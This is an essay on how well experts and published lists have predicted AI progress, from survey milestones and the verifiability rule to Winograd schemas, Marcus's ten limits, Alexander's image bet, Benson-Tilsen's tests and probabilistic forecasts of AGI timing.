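Experts might be able to judge intuitively which tasks are tractable, even if nobody can state a rule. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) provides a way to check. It reports a 2019 survey that asked AI researchers about 22 milestones, 18 of them from Grace's 2016 survey, and includes the answers to both surveys.

Two of the milestones were folding laundry and composing a hit song. In the 2019 wording, a machine must fold laundry "as well and as fast as the median human clothing store employee". For the other milestone, it must produce a complete audio file of a song that reaches the US Top 40.

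Some researchers estimated the chance that AI would manage a task within ten years, and others estimated how many years it would take for the chance to reach 50%. Each researcher answered about only a few tasks, so each median in this table comes from 11 to 20 people.

| Survey and question | Folding laundry | Top 40 song |
|---|---|---|
| 2016, chance within ten years | 55% | 28% |
| 2016, years until a 50% chance | 5.5 | 10 |
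| 2019, chance within ten years | 80% | 60% |
| 2019, years until a 50% chance | 10 | 5.5 |

In 2016 researchers expected laundry to come first whichever question they answered, but in 2019 the order depended on the question. With so few respondents, this difference could easily be due to chance, but it doesn't suggest that AI researchers had a firm idea of which task was harder.

The ten years in the 2016 survey ended in the summer of 2026, and neither task has a clear result. For laundry, the public has little evidence except companies' videos. Newman (2026) warns in *14 Reasons Robotics is Hard* that a video may show the one success in 100 attempts, or a scene the company arranged to avoid anything the robot can't handle. A fair test would time a robot and a shop assistant folding the same pile of shirts.

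Widely available programs can turn a written request into a finished song. In November 2025 a song by an AI act called Breaking Rust topped Billboard's chart of country downloads, though a few thousand sales can be enough to do so. Reaching the Top 40 also takes publicity and luck, and Narayanan counts picking hits among the tasks that people can't do reliably either. The 2016 survey avoided part of this problem by asking when a task would be *feasible*, but it defined that as one of the best-funded labs being able to manage the task within a year if it chose to, which is partly a matter of opinion.

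Still, the 2016 researchers seem to have had the order wrong, since anyone with a phone can now have a computer write a passable song, but hardly anyone has a machine that can fold their laundry.

The researchers were further off about mathematics. Their median estimate was a 5% chance that AI would match the best entrants in the Putnam, an undergraduate competition, within ten years. AI has since solved problems that professional mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. Applying Moravec's paradox would have produced a better forecast than theirs, since people find the Putnam much harder than laundry.

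The survey's forecasts about games show a similar pattern. Zhang and colleagues calculated that the 2016 forecasts implied AI would reach about four milestones by the start of 2022. It reached two, a difference small enough to be chance. But the researchers were worse at predicting which milestones AI would reach. They expected it to beat the best people at Angry Birds, a game about knocking down towers with a catapult, before reaching any other milestone on the list, probably by 2020. They gave AI an even chance of mastering a large set of old Atari games by late 2033. DeepMind announced a program that beat the human standard on the Atari games in March 2020, while Angry Birds was still unsolved in June 2022.

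Zhang and colleagues suggest that Angry Birds may have been feasible all along, and that no large company had tried it. University labs, which usually have less computing power, had won the game's annual contest in most years. The contest's organisers, however, thought the game was difficult for current methods. An outsider can't easily tell a hard task from a neglected one, which is a problem for any rule that relies on the order in which tasks are solved.

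### Tasks that a computer can check

A more recent rule is that AI masters verifiable tasks first. A task is verifiable if someone can check the result easily and reliably, as with a formal proof or a game of chess. Reinforcement learning works well on such tasks because a program can check millions of attempts. Narayanan contrasts this with legal reasoning, where an AI could write millions of arguments but could not find out immediately and accurately which ones are good.

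In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. In one of their projects, AI agents tried to do open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers.

AI models also did poorly when METR added tasks requiring judgment to its tests, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports AI Models Lag on Judgment-Heavy Tasks* (2026). METR asked models to design new ways of evaluating AI, and its researchers considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Yet in METR's original tests, which included a lot of coding, the length of the tasks the best models could complete had been doubling every four months.

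These results are good evidence of a gap, but it is less clear whether the gap is growing. To find out, somebody would have to measure open-ended work in the same way at least twice, and Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues describe their findings in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* as first results. Older benchmarks can't fill in the history because, as Kapoor and colleagues point out, benchmarks favour tasks that people can specify precisely and grade automatically. AI might have improved a good deal at open-ended work without anyone recording it.

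The rule would not have sorted image recognition and Go correctly. The rules of Go determine who has won, so a computer could always check the result of a finished game with very little computation. Checking a program's label for a photograph requires a label from a person, and collecting those labels was slow and expensive before ImageNet. If verifiability determined the order, computers would have mastered Go around the same time as chess and well before image recognition, but they mastered it last of the three.

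Being able to check results mattered in both cases, since AlexNet learned from labelled photographs and AlphaGo from finished games. But Go players had known who won their games for thousands of years, while a method that could learn enough from those results was still missing.

Language models are an even bigger exception to the verifiability rule. No program can reliably check whether a letter of condolence is tactful, yet models could write a decent one while they were still making mistakes in simple arithmetic. On Hendrycks and colleagues' test, GPT-4 did better at reading and writing than at mathematics. It had learned mostly by imitating text, which requires a huge number of examples but no way to check answers. In 2022 someone might reasonably have proposed that AI masters whatever people have written down most often. The verifiability rule became popular after reasoning models succeeded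 with a different kind of training, and it may become outdated when the training changes again.

AI still does badly at many tasks whose results are easy to check. Anyone can see whether a shirt is neatly folded, for example. In the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles, a program can immediately check whether the player has succeeded, but GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 both scored below 1% in spring 2026. The clearest counterexample is exam timetabling. A computer can quickly check that no pupil has two exams at once, but most computer scientists believe no method can always find such a timetable quickly for a large school.

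Besides a way to check results, reinforcement learning requires that the model can make many attempts without much time or expense, and that some attempts go better than others. A Go program that plays against itself wins half its games from the start, so it always has something to learn from. A robot learning to fold shirts needs real shirts and real time, unless its makers can simulate cloth accurately. Someone guessing the combination to a safe learns almost nothing from a wrong guess, however quickly they can check it.

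Benson-Tilsen's version of the rule includes some of these other conditions. He expects AI to advance gradually from tasks that are short, common and easy to judge to tasks that are long, unusual and hard to judge. This fits METR's results fairly well, but his version is harder to apply because a task can be short but unusual, or long but easy to judge, and he gives no way of weighing these properties against each other.

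*Cognitive Dark Matter* (Mineault, Griffiths and Escola, 2026) proposes instead that AI's abilities are uneven because it lags in mental functions that affect what people do but are hard to infer from their behaviour. Examples include lifelong learning, common sense, and the flexibility to change one's approach. A record of a chess player's moves, for instance, seldom shows how she realised that her plan was failing.

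The card-sorting test that Hendrycks and colleagues use would be a good way to compare the two ideas. The hidden rule changes during the test, and the player has to notice. A computer can score the test instantly, so if verifiability were enough, AI should have mastered it early. If Mineault and colleagues are right, AI should master it late, because it depends on flexibility. GPT-5's score of zero favours their explanation. But a developer could easily generate millions of card games and train a model on them. If the model also got better at abandoning a bad plan in the middle of a coding project, that would support the verifiability explanation. If it only got better at sorting cards, the result would favour Mineault and colleagues' explanation.

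## How later lists of missing abilities have fared

Since AlexNet, researchers have published many lists of abilities that AI lacks, usually illustrated with tasks no machine could do at the time. For almost all of these tasks, a system could learn the task without gaining the ability it was meant to test. For example, a model could learn to sort cards without getting any better at changing its approach. To score a list fairly, we have to check both whether a system has since done the task and whether it has gained the ability.

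Most of these lists concern AGI, so nobody can say yet which of the unsolved items will matter. For now they are simply open.

### The foot on the scale

Andrej Karpathy wrote his list about a single photograph in October 2012, shortly after AlexNet's win. According to Eversberg (2024), in *Revisiting Karpathy's "State of Computer Vision and AI"*, the photograph shows one of Barack Obama's staff weighing himself in a university locker room in 2010. Obama stands behind him with a toe on the scale.

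*The state of Computer Vision and AI* (Karpathy, 2012) lists what a person understands within half a second of seeing a photograph of President Obama pressing his toe on a scale while another man weighs himself. Some of the people in the picture are only reflections in mirrors. The toe will make the reading too high. The man can't see it and will soon be confused, and probably unhappy, since people are sensitive about their weight. The others are laughing because they expect his confusion, and they find it funnier because the president is causing it.

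He named hurdles but set no deadline. He thought that collecting the right training data would be as big a problem as drawing the right conclusions from it, and that a computer might need a body and years of experience in the world. He didn't believe people who argued that lots more images, video and text, plus a clever learning algorithm, would be enough.

The argument Karpathy rejected turned out to be close to correct. In May 2022 a DeepMind researcher tried the photograph on a system called Flamingo. According to *Flamingo* (Azerbayev, 2023), DeepMind had taken a finished language model and a finished vision network and trained only the connections between them, using web pages with pictures, 1.8 billion captioned images and 27 million short captioned videos. Karpathy had wondered how anyone would begin to gather data on how a scale works, but people had been writing about scales, and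 about why things are funny, for years. The system didn't need a body, so researchers bypassed that hurdle.

The Decoder's *Deepmind gives a taste of Google's possible answer to ChatGPT* quotes Karpathy calling the demonstration "not exactly convincing, but cute". Flamingo had made mistakes, and the questions had steered it towards the joke, but Karpathy thought it was making progress. Chatbots now explain the photograph without leading questions.

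That is weaker evidence than it sounds, because Karpathy's explanation has been online since 2012 and a model may well have read it. The photograph is also well known enough that Azerbayev's lecture slides call it "Andrej Karpathy's CV Challenge". A new photograph is a better test. Chatbots can usually explain those too, although some items on the list lagged behind others. *How Well Does GPT-4o Understand Vision?* tested models of GPT-4o's generation on standard vision tasks and found them clearly better at recognising what things were than at geometry, and worse than specialist programs at every task. Those models are old now, but they show that a system could understand the joke in Karpathy's photograph with only a vague grasp of the mirrors.

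### Winograd schemas

One of Yudkowsky's panellists picked pronoun puzzles, which go back to a pair of sentences Terry Winograd wrote in 1972. The first is "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." The second replaces "feared" with "advocated", so that "they" refers to the demonstrators instead of the councilmen. Hector Levesque proposed in 2010 that puzzles like this could replace the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation.

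The pairs make cheating difficult. As Kocijan, Davis and colleagues explain in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022), a program sees only one sentence from each pair, chosen at random. A trick that ignores the changed word, such as always picking the nearest noun, is right for one sentence and wrong for the other, so it scores 50% on average. Levesque also banned pairs that a program could solve by word association. For example, a puzzle about whether a racing car or a school bus was going "so fast" would not qualify, because "racing car" and "fast" often appear together.

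In a 2016 contest, no program did much better than chance. *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023) reports that the first program to beat chance, in 2018, scored 57.1%. The record rose to 72.5% in May 2019 and 90.1% that November. The successful programs were language models trained on a lot of text and then on many similar pronoun puzzles.

Several people had warned that this would happen. Douglas Hofstadter, who had been wrong about chess, was right this time. He wrote to Davis in February 2011 that "very smart engineering types" would find clever tricks for this one kind of sentence without making progress on the problem of understanding. Another researcher, Ed Hovy, said that spring that a smart graduate student could probably solve the test, and Vid Kocijan was a graduate student when he built the first program to do much better than chance on it.

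Kocijan and colleagues, three of whom had promoted the challenge, concede that solving the puzzles doesn't show common sense. The 2019 programs could pick the right noun but couldn't explain why the trophy didn't fit in the suitcase. In 2013 the researcher Charles Ortiz had suggested asking for that explanation.

Chatbots can now answer that question and most everyday questions like it. Much of the ability therefore came with larger language models, a few years after the puzzles were solved. Solving the puzzles was poor evidence of common sense, but the jump in performance in 2019 turned out to be a good sign that language models were worth watching.

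### Marcus's ten limits

Gary Marcus, one of Kocijan's co-authors, published a longer list in *Deep Learning* in January 2018 (Marcus, 2018). He asked whether neural networks with many layers were nearing the limit of what they could do, and argued that AGI would need other techniques as well.

| Limit | Example | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Needs too much data | Learning from one definition that a "schmister" is a sister aged between 10 and 21 | Example solved, but training still takes enormous amounts of text |
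| Transfers badly to new situations | A program that played the video game Breakout failed when the paddle moved slightly | Better, but still weak in unfamiliar games |
| Has no natural grasp of hierarchy | Sentences with a clause inside another clause | Solved for ordinary language |
| Struggles to infer what a text leaves unsaid | Who leaves in "John promised Mary to leave" and "John promised to leave Mary" | Example solved |
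| Is opaque | A network has millions of weights with no readable labels | Open |
| Makes little use of prior knowledge | Whether you can make a salad out of a polyester shirt | Example solved |
| Can't tell causes from correlations | Taller children know more words | Example solved, ability disputed |
| Assumes a stable world | Google's flu forecasts missed the peak of the 2013 season | Open |
| Can't be fully trusted | A network took a 3D-printed turtle for a rifle | Open |
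| Is hard to engineer with | No guarantees of the kind an engineer can give for parts of an aircraft | Open |

Marcus's list has no deadlines. Nine of its ten headings contain the words "thus far", which was fair of him but means that nothing that happened by a particular year could prove him wrong.

His boldest remark was about questions like the salad one. He wrote that, as far as he knew, nobody had even tried to answer them with deep learning, and he took them as a sign that AI also needed entirely different tools. Language models learned to answer them from text. Nearly all the solved examples in the table are questions in words, and the same method solved them together, so they count as closer to one surprise than to five.

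The open items are mostly about reliability, which matters a great deal when a neural network controls something like a power station. But they haven't stopped AI from doing difficult intellectual work, just as vulnerability to adversarial images didn't stop AlexNet from winning the ImageNet contest.

Marcus traced many of the ten problems, including the need for data and the ease of fooling a network, to networks' failure on inputs unlike any in their training. He had demonstrated this failure in 1997 by training small networks to copy binary numbers, using only even numbers. They copied new even numbers correctly but turned 15 into 14. The last binary digit of an even number is always 0, so the networks had learned to output 0 for that digit every time.

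Developers have largely avoided this problem by training models on so much data, including much of the internet, that they are rarely given anything unlike it. The problem therefore matters less, even if nobody has solved it. Models can still do very badly on unfamiliar tasks, such as the environments in ARC-AGI-3.

Marcus also expected progress to come from combining neural networks with older techniques based on explicit symbols and rules. He can claim to have been partly right, since models now write and run their own programs, and some of their proofs go through a proof checker. But a neural network still decides which program to write.

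### Russell's missing breakthroughs

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, gave a shorter list in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. He thought human-level AI needed several conceptual breakthroughs, and he discussed four of them without predicting dates for them.

The first missing ability was language and common sense. Programs of the time could pull simple facts out of a text but couldn't do much with them. Language models now mostly have this ability because developers made them bigger and trained them better, which is not what most people in 2019 meant by a conceptual breakthrough.

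The second was cumulative learning, the way scientists build new concepts and theories on old ones. Models can use centuries of accumulated ideas because those ideas are in their training text. They are much worse at adding new ideas and then building on them. Patel and others now call a similar ability continual learning.

Russell's third item was discovering useful high-level actions. A baby that has learned to stand up can treat standing as a single step in a longer plan, without thinking about each muscle. Agents now carry out long tasks, especially in programming, but they were trained on many descriptions of how people divide up such work, so it is hard to say how much they discover for themselves.

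The last ability was managing mental activity, or deciding what to think about next. Reasoning models do much of this. They try an approach and go back if it isn't working. They learned this through training on problems with checkable answers, and they are less reliable on other kinds.

This makes one item mostly solved, two partly solved and one open. Russell's list has lasted better than Marcus's, in that its second and third items still appear on current lists under new names. But Russell gave almost no tests that an outsider could apply, so a more or less generous judge could easily reach a different score.

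### A raven with a key in its mouth

The blogger Scott Alexander's bet is the easiest case to score because it had written terms and a date. In June 2022 the image generator DALL-E 2 could capture the general mood of a request but got the details wrong. When Alexander asked for a red sphere on a blue cube with a yellow pyramid to the right, it produced the right shapes and colours in the wrong arrangements. He guessed that a slightly better language model would fix most of this, and that a few months of research might be enough.

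Alexander reports in *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months* that a reader called Vitor disagreed, writing that truly solving the problem "seems AI-complete to me". The two bet $100 on whether an image generator could get three of five test requests right by 1 June 2025, with ten attempts at each. Surge AI lists the requests, which included a stained-glass woman in a library with a raven on her shoulder and a key in the raven's mouth, and a llama with a bell on its tail.

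Alexander declared victory prematurely, after three months. Critics pointed out that the llama had no bell on its tail and that a robot had replaced the farmer. Two and a half years into the bet, according to *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3*, a Google system managed four of the five images with only four attempts at each, but failed on the raven. In *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* (2025), Alexander claimed the win again, this time with good reason.

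The terms were generous to him. Suppose a program gets each request right only one time in ten. Its chance of at least one success in ten attempts is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

and its chance of managing this for at least three of the five requests is about 77%. A program that failed nine times out of ten would therefore probably have won the bet. Vitor noticed this soon after agreeing to the terms, and didn't try to back out.

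In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus accepts that Alexander won on the specifics but denies that the general problem of compositionality, understanding a whole through its parts and how they fit together, is solved. Alexander himself noted that image generators still had trouble with very complicated requests, and compared this to running out of working memory.

Image generators have kept improving. Marcus had once cited their inability to draw a horse riding an astronaut. In April, Willison (2026) posted a picture made with ChatGPT Images 2.0 in which a horse rides an astronaut who is riding a pelican on a bicycle.

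No one would call an image generator a general intelligence for drawing such pictures. So either drawing them was never AI-complete, or the programs still haven't *truly* solved the problem. Vitor's wording allows either interpretation.

### New puzzles and an old video game

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, published the first ARC puzzles in 2019. He argued that a test of intelligence should measure how efficiently a system learns a new skill, because enough practice or programming can make a machine good at nearly any fixed task. So he made each puzzle different.

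The winner of a 2020 contest solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles. In December 2024 OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7% within the organisers' cost limit, and 87.5% with far more computing. The first version of the test had stayed hard for AI systems for five years, while the second, released in March 2025, stayed hard for less than a year and a half.

Leading models nevertheless failed almost completely at the third version in spring 2026. So progress on the earlier puzzles had shown that models could find new rules from a few examples, but it had not given them a general ability to work out what to do in an unfamiliar environment. By August, Claude Opus 5 was ahead of the other models, and if the pattern holds, models will eventually master the third version too.

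In July 2025, MIRI used Pokémon to illustrate AI's trouble with memory and planning. *But aren't there big obstacles to reaching superintelligence?* warns readers against laughing at these failures, since AI was struggling to talk coherently in 2019 and success at that was not twenty years away.

When MIRI made this remark, Google had already announced, in May 2025, that Gemini 2.5 Pro had finished *Pokémon Blue*. GPT-5 finished *Pokémon Red* that August. Both models played through software that enthusiasts had written for the purpose, which mapped where the player had been and stored notes between steps. The example was solved before MIRI's remark or within weeks of it, but long-term memory is still widely listed as missing.

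### Benson-Tilsen's three tests

In 2025 Ryan Greenblatt told Benson-Tilsen that he would persuade more people if he named things AI wouldn't do soon, in terms that others could judge. Benson-Tilsen named three in the discussion under *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*. He said AI wouldn't soon come up, on its own, with many mathematical concepts that mathematicians find as interesting as human ones. He also said it wouldn't soon do insightful science on its own, or perform as well as the language models of the day after training on 300 times less data.

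The data test is the easiest to judge, and no developer has announced anything that comes close to passing it. The test isn't especially strict. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion words and pieces of words. A three-hundredth of that is 50 billion, which is still hundreds of times what a person hears and reads while growing up. The BabyLM Challenge's small models used little enough text, but they only matched GPT-2.

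AI models came much closer to passing the other two tests in 2026. In February a group of mathematicians ran a challenge called First Proof, which gave entrants a week to solve ten research-level questions with their AI models. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) explains that the mathematicians had picked questions unlikely to be in any model's training data. OpenAI reported solving six.

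In May an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture from 1946. The conjecture concerns the most pairs of points that can lie exactly one unit apart when a given number of points are placed on a flat surface. Four points, for example, can make five such pairs if they form two equilateral triangles with a shared side. Erdős thought that for large numbers of points this maximum could grow only very slightly faster than the number of points, but the model found arrangements in which the count grows faster than that.

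OpenAI then tried an early version of its next model on problems where nobody had made progress on the main question for at least ten years, and published ten results in August. According to Willison (2026), each cost less than $2,000, though OpenAI didn't say how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success.

In September GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely hard problems on which the best score had been about 5% fourteen months earlier. The model also solved the only problem in the set that no AI had yet solved, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

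A proof of the Unique Games Conjecture appeared in October. For many problems, such as exam timetabling, finding the best answer takes too long, so programmers use quick methods guaranteed to get within a certain distance of it. The proof implies that, for many of these problems, even a slightly better guarantee is as hard to achieve as the best answer itself. In November, AI produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous claim from 1859 about how the prime numbers are spread out.

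None of this clearly meets Benson-Tilsen's first test. FrontierMath measures whether a system can answer questions that mathematicians have written, and someone could answer all of them without inventing a concept. *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* (Schneier, August 2026) divides the year's results into counterexamples to statements people had been trying to prove and applications of known techniques in places where experts hadn't known or thought to use them. The unit distance result is one of the counterexamples.

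The Unique Games proof doesn't fit so neatly into either. Aaronson (2026) reports in *The Mathocalypse* that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction. The construction is the best candidate so far for an original concept, but Benson-Tilsen asked for many. It will become an interesting concept only if mathematicians go on to use it for other things, which will take a few years to find out.

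In 2023 he had explained why a single new definition wouldn't satisfy him. A short program could print a long list of definitions of the form "a space in which everything with property P also has property Q", and a few would probably be both new and useful. But he would have been astonished if a model had been the first to think of one of the standard ways of measuring curvature. He also said he would be fairly impressed by a model that could reliably tell valid proofs from invalid ones, and the models of 2026 can do much more than that.

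In July 2023 Ben Pace, another commenter in the same discussion, suggested that Benson-Tilsen's view implied that within three years language models would produce no new concept that caught on in any field, for example by appearing in a widely cited paper. Benson-Tilsen roughly agreed, but allowed for marginal cases in which a model helped somebody. July 2026 passed without a clear example, though several results from that summer were too new to have been cited much. He was narrowly right, and the Unique Games proof arrived three months after the deadline.

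Whether AI has passed the test about insightful science depends on the words "on its own". A proof of the Unique Games Conjecture is clearly insightful, but people had chosen the problem and had known for two decades that it was important. Anthropic (2026) noticed the same division of labour in a physics result that February, where people identified the problem and a model simplified and generalised the formulas. Kapoor and colleagues gave AI agents open-ended research, which left much more to the agents, and expert reviewers rejected the papers.

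In Epoch AI's *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time*, the mathematician Daniel Litt similarly points out that a model can save him from searching a paper for a lemma, but he may still be waiting for a good idea. The autumn's proofs show that models sometimes produce the good idea too, but nobody has measured how often. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) finds that AI is clearly increasing the amount of mathematics people produce, with submissions to the main preprint server doubling in some areas within a year, but that the value of these contributions is hard to quantify.

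| Test | Closest result by December 2026 | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Many interesting mathematical concepts, unaided | The new construction in the Unique Games proof | No, though there is now one good candidate |
| Insightful science on its own | Proofs of famous conjectures | Yes if people may choose the problem, otherwise no |
| Equal performance with 300 times less data | Small models that match GPT-2 | No |

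### Moved goalposts

After enough episodes like these, critics accuse the sceptics of moving the goalposts. A sceptic says that AI will never really understand language because it can't do some particular task. When AI does it, the sceptic says that the task was only an example and offers another. In one online exchange, Marcus said his main claim was that more training data alone wouldn't cure made-up facts and faulty reasoning, and that this still seemed true. A reader pointed out that he had also used a set of questions to show GPT-2's limits, and that current models answer them perfectly well.

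Benson-Tilsen expected someone to accuse him of moving the goalposts if he rejected a small model that had met his data test by copying a large one. He thinks the demand for precise tests is partly unfair. Juries decide whether a defendant acted on purpose, and people decide whether a job is worth taking, without a definition precise enough to settle a bet. He thinks he should be allowed to say "but you can tell that these AIs don't understand stuff" and have a conversation about that.

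He has a point about juries, but they hear evidence from both sides and then have to reach a verdict. An argument about understanding can go on for ever, and it makes little progress if both sides say they can tell but reach different conclusions, so Greenblatt's request was reasonable.

Hofstadter wrote in 2011, before any program had solved the Winograd puzzles, that solving them wouldn't show understanding, so his reservation can't be called an excuse invented afterwards. Benson-Tilsen also objected in advance to copying from a large model. Chollet did something similar with ARC when he wrote that AGI will have arrived once nobody can make up tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. That rule entitles him to keep producing new versions of ARC, but it also means that no single version was ever the obstacle to AGI.

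Mathematicians are having the same argument about themselves. Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, holds that theorems and proofs were always "the residue of the work, not its product", and that the product is human understanding. William Thurston, one of the leading geometers of the twentieth century, made much the same case in 1994, decades before machines began proving famous theorems in 2026. This makes it less likely that the view is just a convenient response to AI.

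Optimists also change the criteria for success. Alexander's first claim of victory, in 2022, depended on leniency about the robots and bells in the generated images, and Nvidia's chief executive did not define AGI when he announced that it had been achieved.

### Which lists people remember

| List | Deadline | Example | Ability it stood for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karpathy, 2012 | None | Solved | Mostly gained |
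| Levesque's Winograd schemas, 2010 | None | Solved in 2019 | Largely gained some years later |
| Marcus, 2018 | None | Most of the language examples solved | Mixed, with reliability still open |
| Russell, 2019 | None | Few given | Half or more gained |
| Chollet's ARC, 2019 | None | First two versions solved | Partly gained |
| Alexander and Vitor, 2022 | June 2025 | Solved in time | Much improved |
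| MIRI on Pokémon, 2025 | None | Solved with extra software | Open |
| Benson-Tilsen, 2025 | None | One of three arguably met | Open |

A success rate calculated from this table would be misleading, because these are famous lists, and some became famous because they failed. Suppose sceptics make 100 claims about what AI can't do and half turn out wrong. If people keep retelling 30% of the wrong claims, because they are funny, and 10% of the others, then 15 of the 20 remembered claims will be wrong, and sceptics will seem to be mistaken three-quarters of the time. Collections made by sceptics have the opposite bias, since they leave out objections that no longer work.

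Fame also affects how soon an example is solved. Once researchers treat a photograph or a set of puzzles as a challenge, they work on it, train on similar material and announce when they have solved it. A weakness mentioned in passing in an obscure paper gets no such attention and may remain unsolved for years. The "solved" column therefore probably overstates how quickly AI gained the abilities that the examples were meant to illustrate.

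The rows aren't independent either. Language models account for most of the successes, including the salad question and the joke about the scale, much as one good method for judging positions seems to have fixed several separate weaknesses in Go programs. The eight lists therefore provide much less evidence than eight unrelated forecasts would.

To get a better score, one could pick a few hundred AI papers at random from, say, 2018, list the problems each one described as beyond current methods, and ask people who didn't know the authors to judge which have since been solved. Many entries would be too vague to judge, and those would be worth counting too.

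## What a list of hurdles implies about dates

Of the eight well-known lists of things AI couldn't do, only Alexander and Vitor's bet had a deadline. To get a date from a list, a forecaster has to assume something about how the items combine. Some have multiplied the odds of clearing each hurdle. Others have treated the missing ideas as discoveries that arrive at random, or estimated how many months each gap will take to close and added them up. The choice of method can change the date by decades.

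### Multiplying the odds

In 2023 the funder Open Philanthropy held an essay contest that covered, among other topics, the probability of AGI by 2043. Its judges put that probability between about 10% and 45%. In their contest entry, *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) argued that these estimates were far too high.

"Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely" sets a demanding standard. AI must be able to do nearly all valuable work for less than $25 an hour, and companies must be using it on a large scale by 2043. The paper argues that ten things would have to go right for this to happen.

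| What has to happen by 2043 | Chance, if everything above it happens |
|---|---|
| People invent the algorithms | 60% |
| People find a way for AGI to learn faster than humans do | 40% |
| Running it costs less than $25 an hour | 16% |
| People invent good, cheap robots and build them in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and electricity grows enormously | 46% |
| Regulation doesn't derail it | 70% |
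| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% |
| Wars don't derail it | 70% |
| Pandemics don't derail it | 90% |
| Severe depressions don't derail it | 95% |
| All ten | 0.4% |

Only the first two rows are about abilities of the kind on Hendrycks's or Hassabis's lists, and together they come to 24%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought it more likely than not that people would have the algorithms by 2043. The rest of the drop comes from costs, robots, factories and politics. For example, an AI that could do any office job for $100 an hour wouldn't have counted. The low final figure is therefore not a forecast that AI's missing abilities will take a very long time.

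An obvious worry about multiplying is that the events may be connected. Suppose AGI requires people to clear five hurdles by some date, and each has a 60% chance. If the hurdles are independent, the chance of clearing all five is

0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 7.8%

But if a single discovery would clear all five hurdles, and nothing else would clear any of them, the chance of clearing them all is 60%. Missing abilities do seem to be connected, since language models gained several of them together as they got larger.

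Allyn-Feuer and Sanders anticipated this. Each of their percentages is conditional on the earlier steps having happened, so multiplying them is correct however closely the steps are connected. In the example where five hurdles fall together, the first would get 60% and the other four 100%. They also say they adjusted their figures for a world on course for AGI, where they expect more wars and regulation, and expect companies to build chip factories much faster than they do today.

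The arithmetic is fine, but the percentages are very hard to judge. To fill in the row about robots, a forecaster has to imagine that AI can already learn any skill faster than a person and works for less than $25 an hour, then estimate how likely it is that engineers with that much help could make a decent robot. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put the probability at 60%, which looks low.

Small errors in each step's probability also compound when the probabilities are multiplied. In "Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely", Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders multiply ten probabilities to get 0.4%, which corresponds to a typical chance of 58% per step. At 79% per step, the result would be 10%. They admit that any framework with ten factors is "almost fated to produce low odds", though they think theirs is fair.

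A commenter on *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely* objected in detail to the row about learning. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders had argued that people take years to learn many skills because they have to try something, see the result and try again. The commenter replied that tens of thousands of copies of an AI can practise at the same time. The commenter thought that existing methods might need about 10,000 consecutive attempts, so learning even an hour-long task would take only about a year.

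Multiplying the chances of each step also assumes that every step is necessary, and the history of machine vision is a reason to be cautious about that. In 1985 somebody might have thought that a program had to find outlines, judge distances and build three-dimensional models before it could name objects. If they had given each step a 40% chance of being solved by 2012, their forecast for naming objects by then would have been 6.4%. AlexNet named objects that year without explicitly doing any of these things. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders tried to avoid this mistake by keeping their steps general, and it is hard to see how AI could do nearly all physical work without robots. But the step "people invent the algorithms" is too general to show what is missing.

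### Waiting for an unknown number of ideas

Benson-Tilsen doesn't know how many ideas AGI still needs. In *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, he suggests that a forecaster could start from a mixture of Erlang distributions. An Erlang distribution describes how long it takes for a certain number of random events to happen, such as three phone calls.

Suppose important insights about intelligence arrive once every eight years on average, and that a long wait doesn't make the next one any more likely to come soon. If AGI needs only one more, the chance of getting it within t years is

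1 − e^(−t/8)

For ten years, this is 71%. If AGI needs four more, people could find one, two or three of them and still not have AGI, so the formula has to subtract those cases too:

1 − e^(−x) × (1 + x + x²/2 + x³/6), where x = t/8

For ten years, this is only 4%. A forecaster who thinks both cases equally likely should take the average, about 38%.

| Insights needed | Chance within 10 years | Even odds after | 80% range |
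|---|---|---|---|
| One | 71% | 6 years | 1 to 18 years |
| Four | 4% | 29 years | 14 to 53 years |
| One or four, equally likely | 38% | 16 years | 2 to 44 years |

Not knowing how many breakthroughs are left makes the range of possible dates for AGI much wider. It doesn't imply that AGI must be far off, or that it must be close.

If ten years pass without AGI, and nobody can tell which discoveries were among the needed insights, the forecaster's probability that AGI needs four insights rises from 50% to 77%. The chance of AGI in the following ten years is then 33%, slightly lower than it was for the first ten.

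Benson-Tilsen writes that he has "almost no idea" how much more understanding AGI requires, but he gave it only a 3–10% chance of arriving in the 10 to 15 years after 2023. Ignorance alone wouldn't support so low a forecast. Even if insights came only once every 20 years on average, somebody who thought AGI equally likely to need one more insight or four would give it a 20% chance within ten years. To get below 10%, Benson-Tilsen has to believe that one more insight probably won't be enough, or that insights come very slowly. He does think that several are missing, though "not super strongly", and his forecast depends on that belief.

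In a 2025 comment, he was more careful about what he would defend. He said AGI could arrive the following month. But he thought anyone without decisive evidence he didn't know about would be overconfident to expect it by about 2029, and equally overconfident to put the chance of that below 0.05%.

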